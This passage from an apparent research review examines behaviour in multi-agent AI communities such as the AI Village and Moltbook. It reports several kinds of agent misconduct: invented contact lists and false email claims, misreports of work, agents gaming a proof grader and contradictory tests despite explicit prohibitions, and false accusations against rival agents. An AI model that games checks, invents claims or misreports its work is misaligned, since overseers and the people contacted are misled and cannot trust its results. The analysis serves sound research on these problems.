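The AI Village has left a much fuller record. The charity Sage has run it since April 2025 through AI Digest, its project for explaining AI to the public. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (2026), the agents have email accounts and a shared group chat, and they keep their memory files from one goal to the next. After setting a goal, staff typically send only one to four further messages a week. They add new leading models as companies release them. They usually split the agents between two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest.

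At first, any viewer could also write in the chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith writes that this lasted until August 2025, but Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says it ended midway through a merchandise sales competition that began before July. The date matters because she describes the agents' later achievements as almost fully autonomous, including gaining 98 subscribers for a newsletter and recruiting 39 people for an experiment that lacked a control condition.

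Since then, people have mostly set the goals and watched, so the Village is no longer a community of peers in the way Act I was. One exception came in June 2026, when staff brought an experienced event organiser into the chat. AI Digest told the agents that she could object to their plans but ultimately wanted to support their aims.

Researchers can apply for access to nearly the whole record. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026) contains about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million steps of computer use. It also includes a dated list of changes to the prompts, tools and memory system, which helps researchers avoid mistaking the effect of a software update for a new habit the group developed itself. The human messages are timestamped, so researchers should be able to tell when viewers left the chat.

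### Beliefs that spread through the Village

In the spring of 2025, the agents were organising an event in a San Francisco park when o3, a model from OpenAI, referred to a list of 93 contacts. The list did not exist, but every other agent accepted that it did. According to Tekofsky, the group lost more than eight hours to this, which was over four days of work because the Village then ran for two hours a day. Viewers could still write in the chat at the time, but this did not prevent the error.

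Tekofsky blames sycophantic agreement, the tendency of models to go along with what others say. The agents may also have accepted the claim because a colleague's specific, confident report is usually true. One could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent clear evidence that the list is missing. An agent that had trusted its colleague should change its position, while a sycophantic one might continue to agree.

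Controlled experiments come closer to isolating the cause. In one experiment Kozobarich describes, some agents supplied false but persuasive evidence about checkable facts, and other agents later remembered the false claims as true. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* summarises a test by Anthropic in which each agent had information the others lacked and had to argue against a mistaken consensus. More capable models seemed to do better, so the contact list may reflect the models of early 2025 more than current ones.

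Sharing information sometimes helped. When the agents competed to beat as many video games as possible in a week, they announced which games they were winning. Other agents switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the Village staff repeated the competition without the shared chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried. Because the staff changed only one feature, this comparison is better evidence of a cause than anything in the contact-list episode.

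A belief that software bugs were causing the agents' failures spread more slowly. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (2026), Kozobarich and Horwitz, two outside observers, describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its failures on a hostile environment and once led the group in a week of debugging that "documented" 26 bugs. Staff said most of the problems were the agents' own mistakes. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that Claude agents gradually accepted Gemini's account and stopped attempting tasks they could do.

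However, the Claude agents were using the same awkward interface, so they might have concluded on their own that it was broken. One way to check is to trace the names Gemini invented. Any agent might complain about a faulty editor, but another agent is unlikely to come up with "Phantom Edit Desynchronization" independently. With the full record, a researcher could find when each agent first used such a name, whether it had just read a message containing it, and whether it gave up more tasks afterwards.

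### How notes and habits reach later agents

A memory file can preserve a mistake for months, and condensing the file can make it worse. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, gives an example from a charity fundraiser. Gemini 3.1 noticed that the agents were mostly talking to themselves on social networks for AIs, and noted which threads to avoid. When it later condensed its memory, this practical note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

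Errors can also grow as agents use their notes to write to others. During a project to reduce poverty, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. Kozobarich recounts that the agents recorded the rejection as evidence that the tool was useful, to be mentioned in all future outreach. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

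Shared archives seem to matter less. The agents write onboarding guides, lists of lessons and histories of the Village, and they can search the old chat by sending a question to another model that reads it. But Kozobarich finds that they seldom point newcomers to the guides and later rediscover the same lessons. She compares this with TerraLingua, an experiment in a simulated world where agents could leave written artifacts. Information there became more stable when later agents read and reworked the artifacts, but unread artifacts had little effect.

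A newcomer can pick up habits from the recent chat without reading any archive. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser. Like the other agents, it soon began posting heavily on message boards for AIs and then waiting. Tekofsky jokes that it picked up every bad habit in the group. This resembles the test for culture proposed earlier, in which an agent with an empty record joins an established population. But there was only one newcomer, and nobody knows what it would have done alone. To find out, the researchers could give several fresh copies of Kimi the same goal, running some alone, some with the real chat, and some with a chat whose agents behave differently.

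Binksmith says that agents rarely leave the Village because staff want to see what culture emerges over a long time. But low turnover makes culture harder to detect, since a habit that lasts for a year may persist only because the same agents still have it in their memory files. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had spent 419 days in the Village and sent 43,181 messages by the time of AI Digest's profile, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. According to the profile's machine-written summary, Gemini posted hundreds of near-identical messages about waiting.

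### The case for field observation

Defenders argue that important behaviour only appears when nobody has decided in advance what to measure. Anima Labs maintains that isolated evaluations miss most of what is interesting, and that researchers should observe a behaviour before they try to change it. Kozobarich and Horwitz compare their approach to watching an animal in the wild. They point out that a model's odd belief disappears when an ordinary chat ends, whereas in the Village it can affect other agents for weeks. They also admit that the Village's format shapes its agents and that their account is "far from" rigorous. An earlier proposal, *Large Language Model Ethology*, also borrowed its approach from the study of animal behaviour.

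In *A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), Cube Flipper defends close attention to what models write, including about themselves. Without this kind of exploration, Cube Flipper argues, nobody would have noticed how unusual Claude 3 Opus was, let alone looked for the reason. As an analogy, Cube Flipper asks readers to imagine psychologists limited to questionnaires and double-blind tests.

Observing agents in the Village has already led to changes in its rules. Late in 2025, staff discovered that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens reached anyone. Tekofsky says staff could have foreseen such incidents, but not how severe they would be or what form they would take. The Village now requires agents to get approval before contacting people who have not written to them first. One documented incident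 was enough to justify this rule, without an estimate of how often other agents would do the same.

### The case against

Striking events are bound to occur in a record as long as the Village's. An event with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in any message will appear about 12 times in 123,000 messages. Someone who sees only those 12 cannot tell whether the event is rare. Observers can also decide afterwards what counts as a personality or a culture, and Cube Flipper acknowledges that critics accuse the researchers around Anima Labs of confirmation bias.

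The environment can also produce the behaviour that observers attribute to the models. *Break my instrument before I run it* criticises simulations that offer agents an action called "arson_building" and then report that they commit arson. It proposes a world without destructive tools instead, but this choice would influence the results too. *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, a post on Mark Carrigan's blog, includes a text by the Village's agents that likewise calls the Village "just one possible design".

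Comparisons over time are especially difficult. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later models were much more capable. Tekofsky thinks the total fell mainly because fewer people followed the second fundraiser. She attributes the smaller audience partly to viewers no longer being able to join the chat and partly to AI agents having lost their novelty. The agents also directed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether newer models are better at raising money.

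The Village normally has only one copy of each model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro keeps reporting bugs, the cause could be the model or the complaints already in its memory file. Staff once added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with different software and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This suggests the software did not limit Opus's competence much, but it does not show whether two copies with different histories would develop the same habits.

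Controlled studies can separate causes, such as group size, that changed along with much else as the Village grew. Anthropic varied the model generation, the number of agents and the prompt in groups that spent 12 hours making games. Changing the prompt made little difference, but as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the game.

### Claims that the records can support

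Both communities can show that something is possible, but the evidence from the Village is easier to check. Agents often misreport what they did, so AI Digest tells researchers to treat their accounts as claims and compare them with the screenshots. The Village's record is enough to show that something one agent made up can mislead a whole group. Act I's excerpts can show that a model wrote a certain message in a channel with people present, but not how many similar conversations went differently or, unless the excerpt includes it, what came before the message.

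Researchers can also use the Village to measure how often something happened in that group. Staff reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, or about one in 1,700, in which an agent stated an intention to invent information and then did so. Agents also made many false claims without stating any such intention, so this figure does not measure the overall rate of false claims. The summaries may also misrepresent the agents' reasoning. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate model writes the reasoning that viewers see for Gemini, because the relaxed tone of that reasoning does not match the agent's messages.

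The order of events alone doesn't show what caused them. The games without a shared chat help, and tracing invented names from one agent to the next would too. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data, so others may attempt such analyses. But even a complete analysis would describe only one group with one history. It could establish that Claude agents in the Village took the bug stories from Gemini, but testing whether Claude models generally defer to Gemini models would require new groups with fresh copies of both.

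## Telling a group's own behaviour from human direction

The attribution problem is working out where a group's behaviour came from. If a group of agents seems to found a religion, for example, the idea may have come from the models, from the designers who wrote the agents' instructions, or from a person behind one of the accounts. The AI Village's records let an outsider check whether an odd habit began with something a person wrote, but most groups of agents have no such records.

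*Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains why a post's text cannot show whether an agent wrote it on its own or because its owner told it to. The owner could have obtained the same post by telling the agent to write about that topic, in that style, at that time, and readers do not see such instructions.

### A religion that the researchers planted

In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) placed up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft and reported that they engaged in "cultural and religious transmission". The religion was Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion. The evidence comes from a single run with 500 agents. Twenty of them, all starting in the same town, had prompts describing them as passionate believers who "cannot help" inviting others to join. The researchers therefore supplied the doctrine, the missionaries and the motive. They acknowledge this and explain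 that they planted a fixed religion to track how it spread.

The spread is also hard to interpret. The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that said it did not believe in the Spaghetti Monster would have counted as a direct convert. Agents could move up this scale but not down, so the number of converts could never fall. The run shows that the priests' vocabulary reached other agents and other towns, but not that any agent's beliefs or behaviour changed.

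Agents in different towns also came to favour different topics, such as the environment in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. Nobody planted these topics, so they are more likely to have come from the agents themselves. But every agent had a randomly generated personality, so Clearwater may have started with more agents inclined towards pranks.

A smaller experiment on division of labour was better controlled. Thirty agents with the same personality and goal took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept them. Agents did not do this without the software module for tracking what others were doing. But the prompt included an instruction to keep the current subgoal until it was accomplished, so the researchers had asked for some of the persistence they observed.

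Ahn and colleagues write that their agents cannot simulate how institutions such as democracy first emerge, because the models learned from human text. The report prints examples of the prompts, so readers can check all of this.

### Who can post on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have claimed consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and started inventing a secret language.

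Agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer. The owner writes a file that describes the agent's personality, and Moltbook provides files with instructions for using the site. At regular intervals, called heartbeats, OpenClaw activates the agent, which reads the forum and may post or comment.

People can influence what appears on Moltbook in several ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that the owner's files set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, and that some people bypassed agent verification to run spam campaigns. Owners can also tell an agent to post something immediately. According to Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a security hole in the first days allowed anyone to post as any agent.

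Even the number of people involved is uncertain. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million registered agents. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 106,916 accounts on the social network X linked to agents, nearly all to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a custom profile picture nor a description. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts talk about identity, limits its conclusions to text that appears to be written by agents, because it did not verify that the accounts were non-human.

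### Irregular timing as a sign of human involvement

Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents' own activity from activity prompted by people. Moltbook initially instructed agents to check the site every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt agents whenever they like. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

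Suppose one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours apart, and another's are 0.5, 0.5, 14 and 1 hours apart. Both average four hours, but their coefficients are

$$\frac{\sqrt{(0^2+0^2+1^2+1^2)/4}}{4}=0.18 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sqrt{(3.5^2+3.5^2+10^2+3^2)/4}}{4}=1.44.$$

Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The other 46,094 authors, 82% of the total, had too few posts to classify.

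The method assumes that agents post evenly unless a person intervenes, but agents can also post unevenly without intervention, because each one decides at every heartbeat whether to post. If an agent posts with probability $q$, independently each time, the coefficient is $\sqrt{1-q}$, which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats.

Two events during Li's fourteen days also disrupted the rhythm. The site went offline after the security hole became known, for 44 hours according to Li. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, to exclude duplicates, but does not mention removing the gap that the outage left in an agent's record. Then, on 5 February, Moltbook shortened the heartbeat from four hours to 30 minutes, as Zerhoudi and colleagues discovered from archived copies of the instructions. The table shows the results the method would give for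 some invented cases.

| How the posts come about | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts at every four-hour heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent posts at a random half of its heartbeats | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Agent posts every four hours, with 60 such gaps and one of 44 hours | 1.09 | Human-influenced |
| Agent posts every four hours for five days, then every 30 minutes for five days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
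| Person writes all the posts and a script publishes one every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

Li's own figures fit this concern. In two windows of a few days each after the restart, 48% and 39% of active authors looked autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the whole period. Li takes this difference as a sign that some authors are irregular in the long run, but a longer window is also more likely to include an outage or a change of schedule.

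Irregular activity is not necessarily manual, and its timing can even suggest automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of their 40-day dataset. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, typically with bursts of activity less than a second apart. The busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person types that fast, so the researchers concluded that these accounts were automated. Their measure included comments, while Li's covered only posts.

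Even a perfect version of the test would detect only prompts that people send while an agent is running. The priests in Project Sid preached because of instructions they received before the run began. An agent on Moltbook with the same instructions could preach at every heartbeat, and the test would classify it as autonomous.

### The restart as a test

Li checked the method against other signs of human influence. Promotional language, phrases that suggest a completed task and forced statements about being an AI were about equally common regardless of an author's timing (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1, was 0.04). The characteristics of the owners' X accounts were not associated with timing either. Li concludes that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. That may be true, but these measures still don't support the timing method.

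Li therefore relies mainly on the outage. When the site returned on 3 February, it had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to log their agents back in. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the agents with irregular timing were the ones people operated.

But a person had to log every agent back in, even those that otherwise ran by themselves. The agents that returned early were those whose owners noticed the restart quickly. An attentive owner may or may not also dictate posts. The comparison is also partly circular, because an agent that posted both before the outage and soon after it has a long gap in its record, which raises its coefficient.

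The account of the restart is inconsistent as well. Li also explains the high share of regular authors in the days that followed by saying that agents on a heartbeat needed no manual reconfiguration and returned before their owners did. If either order of return counts as support, the restart cannot test the method. The overall figure of 36.9% differs from the 54.8% in the main classification, and the start and end times given for the outage are 68 hours apart, not 44. Li, who worked under great time pressure and with extensive help from AI tools, warns that errors may remain.

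Timing is more informative when it shows something that a person, or a set of independent agents, could hardly do. *Behind the Prompt* suggests looking for agents that respond to an event faster than anyone could write and send an instruction. A response that fast rules out live prompting, but not a standing instruction to comment on such events. Li also found four accounts that produced 32% of all comments in the first part of the study, almost all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment on the same posts so close together, so the accounts were almost certainly coordinated, though a model may still have written the comments.

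### Where the viral stories began

To trace the stories that made Moltbook famous, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked its author's timing, and compared how common the topic was before the outage and after the restart.

| Story | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
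| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven, and stresses that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the stories' original authors had posted enough to classify. Since 84.7% of all classifiable authors fell outside the autonomous category, four authors picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time ($0.847^4\approx0.51$), so finding none is unsurprising.

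The conclusion about the manifestos rests on their sharp decline, which Li attributes to people having to re-establish control of their agents. But talk of "my human" also fell, almost fourfold, more than talk of consciousness did. Li traces that phrase to a suggestion in Moltbook's own instructions that agents share something they had helped their human with. A topic can evidently decline for other reasons, perhaps because many early agents never came back and tens of thousands of new ones joined.

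Finding the first post also matters less if many agents could have reached the topic separately. Pairs of Claude Opus 4 agents, for example, turned to consciousness without anyone steering them, and thousands of agents with similar tendencies could do the same on Moltbook. The first post is more informative for Crustafarianism, because independent agents are unlikely to invent the same name. That post announced a "Church of Molt" with 63 seats left for prophets. Li considers its absurd humour typical of a human author, but language models write that way too, and the agent's owner may or may not have asked for it.

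According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on Moltbook. This is more direct evidence of human involvement in those cases because it requires no assumption about timing.

### Norms, templates and complaints

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied about 148,000 Moltbook accounts over one month and concluded that agents converge on community norms and enforce them. They cite Li but treat the accounts as autonomous agents and do not separate posts by likely authorship.

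To look for norms, they took the 189 communities with at least 100 posts and grouped the posts in each by similarity of content. They then had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. In 130 of the communities, at least one group did.

This procedure detects recurring kinds of posts, which need not be norms in the sense of rules that members object to others breaking. The largest source of recurring posts was a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, whose posts were short commands in a fixed computer format. They made up 57% of all posts in the dataset, and 96% of those on 9 February. The procedure also counted groups of these commands as norms, and the researchers used them to check the model's judgement. The model recognised them almost perfectly, which shows that it can identify a rigid template, but not that members of other communities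 learned their habits from each other. Those members may instead have had the same prior, instructions or operator.

The evidence for enforcement is closer to the usual meaning of the word. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood of token commands in communities unrelated to such schemes. Of these, 305 were complaints, some as blunt as "zero actual conversations". Complaints came from 21 of the 30 communities that had both received token posts and discussed them, and from 30 of the 60 that had only discussed them.

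Someone clearly objected to the spam, but 305 complaints are few in a dataset of more than a million posts, and an annoyed owner could have prompted any of them. The site's instructions also recommended correcting wrong posts. The researchers did not show that the complaints changed anyone's behaviour.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, who had a larger dataset, report "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". They looked mainly at votes and replies. Among 6.7 million comments, they found 1,084 downvotes, and a classifier labelled only 0.01% of the relations between messages as disagreement. The two studies can both be right about what they measured, since some accounts wrote their own posts complaining about spam, but hardly any used downvotes or replies to confront others.

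The studies also reach different conclusions about communities, partly because they address different questions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities with at least ten posts covered a mix of nearly every topic, and that the travel community contained nothing about travel. A community without its own subject can still have a recurring type of post.

### Findings that survive uncertain authorship

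Some results hold for almost any mix of authors. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share $r$ of all cases, and that agents acting on their own account for a share $a$ of those cases. The rate among these agents must then lie between

$$\frac{r-(1-a)}{a}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{r}{a},$$

or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range. The lower limit assumes that everyone else always showed the behaviour, and the upper limit that nobody else did.

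| Finding | Observed rate | Range if agents acted alone in half of cases | Range if they did so in 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author never returned to a thread with comments | 91.4% | 83–100% | 43–100% |
| Post about token spam was a complaint | 34.4% | 0–69% | 0–100% |

The finding by Zerhoudi and colleagues that authors rarely return to their threads therefore holds even if there is considerable doubt about who those authors are. With the same doubt, we can't attribute the complaints found by Feng and colleagues to the group itself, because people could have prompted all of them.

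The finding that sustained exchanges were rare is similarly robust. Two accounts had commented on each other's posts in 1.1% of connections in Li's data, 2.9% in Feng and colleagues' and 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues', compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that the network as a whole resembled a human one, with short paths between accounts, but suggests that it may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online. Popularity was also extremely uneven. In an analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a tenth of posts received almost 97% of upvotes.

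These results describe Moltbook, not agent societies in general. Until about March, the checklist that agents followed at each heartbeat did not include looking for replies to their own posts. The site's examples also always used the "general" community, which ended up with 63% of all posts. Such patterns may come from the designers' set-up even if no owner ever intervened.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this by comparing activity before and after six changes to the instructions. After Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell from 33 to 4. After it told agents not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. Owners are unlikely to have all changed their habits at once, so a sudden shift suggests that agents were responding to the instructions, even if we don't know who wrote each post. But the comparisons had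 no control group, several changes coincided with swings in the number of accounts or amount of spam, and the site itself enforced some limits.

The researchers attribute habits that persisted through all six changes, such as the agents' flattering tone, to the models. Those habits could also come from instructions that stayed the same or from the owners' files. To separate these causes, researchers could register their own agents with known models and files, then let some post on their heartbeats, dictate posts to others and use scripts to publish the rest. Li acknowledges that no such set of posts with known origins has been available for the timing method. These posts would show how often the method mistakes an unattended agent for a person, and whether Crustafarianism or anything like it appears when nobody asks for it.

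## Norms and rule-breaking among agents that share a task

Agents on Moltbook lost nothing by complaining about spam, and their owners may have prompted the complaints. Whether agents enforce a rule on each other is easier to tell when breaking it benefits them and nobody steers them during the run. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026) describes such a case, which Google DeepMind came across while studying how a large group of agents collaborates.

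### One hundred agents and 71 problems

According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, researchers had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents try to prove 71 mathematical statements, some easy and others conjectures that nobody had proved. A program called the grader checked each submission. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, which automatically received every proof the grader accepted. In every agent's prompt, the researchers forbade attempts to get around the grader and warned that such submissions would earn zero credit.

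In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that let false proofs through. Others learned the shortcut from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had gotten the remaining 34 problems accepted as solved.

| Role | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the shortcut despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
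| Objectors | 24 | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on proofs and never learned of it |

Only 38 agents knew about the shortcut, and 24 of these (63%) objected. The other 62 never had to decide whether to use it, so their honest work is not evidence that they would have refused. The roles also overlap, since at least two converts reported the flaw and proposed fixes.

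These numbers come from one run of one model. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the share of objectors could still vary widely. At least one objector suspected that the problems were a test of its alignment, and that suspicion may have influenced its protest.

### Why hesitant agents gave in

The researchers' threat was weak even for an agent that believed it, because an agent that fails to prove anything also gets zero credit. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1, honest work succeeds with probability $s$, and the organisers detect a false proof with probability $q$. Cheating then pays whenever

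$$1-q>s.$$

If an honest attempt at an open conjecture has a 5% chance of success, cheating pays unless the chance of detection is at least 95%. With an additional penalty $F$ for detected cheating, the condition becomes

$$1-q-qF>s.$$

If the organisers detect half of all false proofs, a penalty of 0.9 removes the advantage, so taking away the credit for one earlier problem would be enough.

During the run, both probabilities shifted in favour of cheating. Each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first. If agents claimed the last 34 problems at an even pace, an agent that needed another 20 minutes for an honest proof had a 26% chance of submitting it in time. Agents also saw the grader accept false proofs without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Each agent in the swarm that cheated made cheating more attractive to the next, whereas in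 the public goods game described earlier, the gain from free riding is the same whatever the others do.

An agent's written reasons do not prove that its peers caused it to change its behavior. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested peer influence directly by assigning it at random. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model and one scripted teammate. Every agent had a coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass them all. After the agents ran their tests, the teammate posted that it had cheated, posted that it had reported the contradiction honestly, or stayed silent. The table shows how many agents cheated, out of 60 per model in each condition.

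| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Both overall differences were statistically significant, but DeepSeek accounts for most of them. Among the other six models, 217 of 360 agents cheated when the teammate was silent, 219 when it cheated and 207 when it was honest. Most GPT agents had cheated before the teammate posted, and none of them read the message.

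The cheating teammate also claimed that everyone did it. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. Some called it "the team norm", usually with only this one message as evidence.

Hardly any agents confronted the cheating teammate. Although 332 of 420 agents read its confession, agents in only nine of the 140 teams posted anything, and two Claude Opus agents urged it to tell its user. The Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports to the user, while the other models did so in at most 20%. The instructions prohibited discussing tasks in the chat, so agents may have stayed silent there because they were following instructions rather than because they tolerated the cheating.

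### Objecting without the power to sanction

Several objectors in the DeepMind swarm confronted their peers. Prover-beta privately told three others that the published proofs were fake, then stopped working in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Other objectors asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems.

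Agents that objected sent their complaints to a feedback tool that nobody monitored during the run. They could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Boycotting gave them no leverage either, because it left more problems for the agents that cheated.

According to The Next Web, the researchers compare the library to a commons, a resource that many people share. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage commons such as fisheries and pastures, and identified conditions under which they last. The swarm met few of them:

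| Condition in lasting human commons | In the swarm |
|---|---|
| Users help to make the rules | The researchers set them |
| Users can monitor each other | The library was open to all, but 62 agents did not notice in time |
| Penalties start small and grow with repeated breaches | Agents could impose none |
| Users can settle disputes quickly | The researchers read the complaints after the run |

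*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes graduated sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning, then faces limits on how often it can act, suspended privileges and finally a ban. The paper also points out that agents may keep no lasting memory and have little to lose socially, so deterrence alone is unreliable. Even when an agent can't remember a penalty and learn from it, a limit or ban can still contain the damage, and a notice to the agent's operator may lead to a fix.

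A better grader would have prevented this episode. But the researchers argue that fixing flaws one after another becomes a race in which the agents that exploit them are faster and more persistent. Sanctions would still have needed a reliable way to tell real proofs from false ones, so they complement a better grader rather than replace it.

### Whether agents use sanctions

In experiments with people, contributions usually rise when members can pay to punish free riders. Language models respond less consistently. When Bin Tareaf added this option to a public goods game, final contributions fell for four of nine open-weight models. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found no gain in cooperation for any size of Qwen 2.5, an older model family.

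An earlier experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), let seven agents choose in each round between a group with punishments and rewards and a group without them. The ratio of punishments to rewards was below 1 for every model tested, compared with 1.66 for people in a similar experiment. A reward only moved a token from one member to another, whereas a punishment took three tokens from a free rider and cost the punisher one. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

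Agents may also fail to include punishment when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) studied groups of six agents that proposed rules and voted on them. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that members pay to punish each other. The agents preferred minimum contributions and penalties that nobody was assigned to enforce. The researchers attribute this to reluctance to punish fellow members, but only ten of the runs used the public goods game, the one with an explicit option to punish.

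An automated search outside the group did produce a rule to punish anyone who contributed less than the maximum. In the public goods game, groups given the resulting rules scored 0.47 on a measure of productivity, survival and conflict, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own. But enforcement can also make a harmful rule more harmful. When the researchers changed the game so that the common pot shrank instead of growing, the rules still forced members to contribute, and groups given them scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for groups that wrote their own.

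*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares groups that have a manager with the power to punish to groups without one. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one. The manager may have added very little, though, because only the groups with a manager could talk, and talking alone raised Grok's rate from 4.5% to 95%.

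Comparing mixed-model groups that could talk both with and without a manager is fairer. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in mixes that included Qwen Plus, which contributed nothing on its own, and by 0.5 points in the mix without it. Even these differences are uncertain, because each condition had only five runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate without a manager or talking was 96% in one set of runs and 55.5% in another.

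When managers received a salary, agents from every model except GPT-4o offered private deals to win or keep the position. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model re-elected their manager in all 27 elections.

### False accusations

Agents can use enforcement to get rid of rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated social media marketing, competition between chatbots, and fishing. Half of the agents in each population were misaligned. In one version, the researchers produced them by training a model on unrelated bad advice and insecure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest system a single report permanently removed the accused.

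In the marketing and chatbot settings, misaligned agents falsely accused their competitors, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as misaligned ones. In the fishing setting, misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others hurt them too. The researchers chose the share of misaligned agents, so these results show how a reporting system can fail but not how often it would fail.

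The most dependable remedy kept track of each agent's reliability. An agent with $v$ confirmed and $f$ false reports has the score

$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

The lower an agent's score, the less its reports count towards triggering a check. The system removes the accused only if the check confirms a breach. The factor $k$ makes false reports affect the score more than accurate ones, and the sum makes each false report lower it more than the last. The table shows the effect on an agent that makes equal numbers of accurate and false reports, with $k=3$ in the last two columns.

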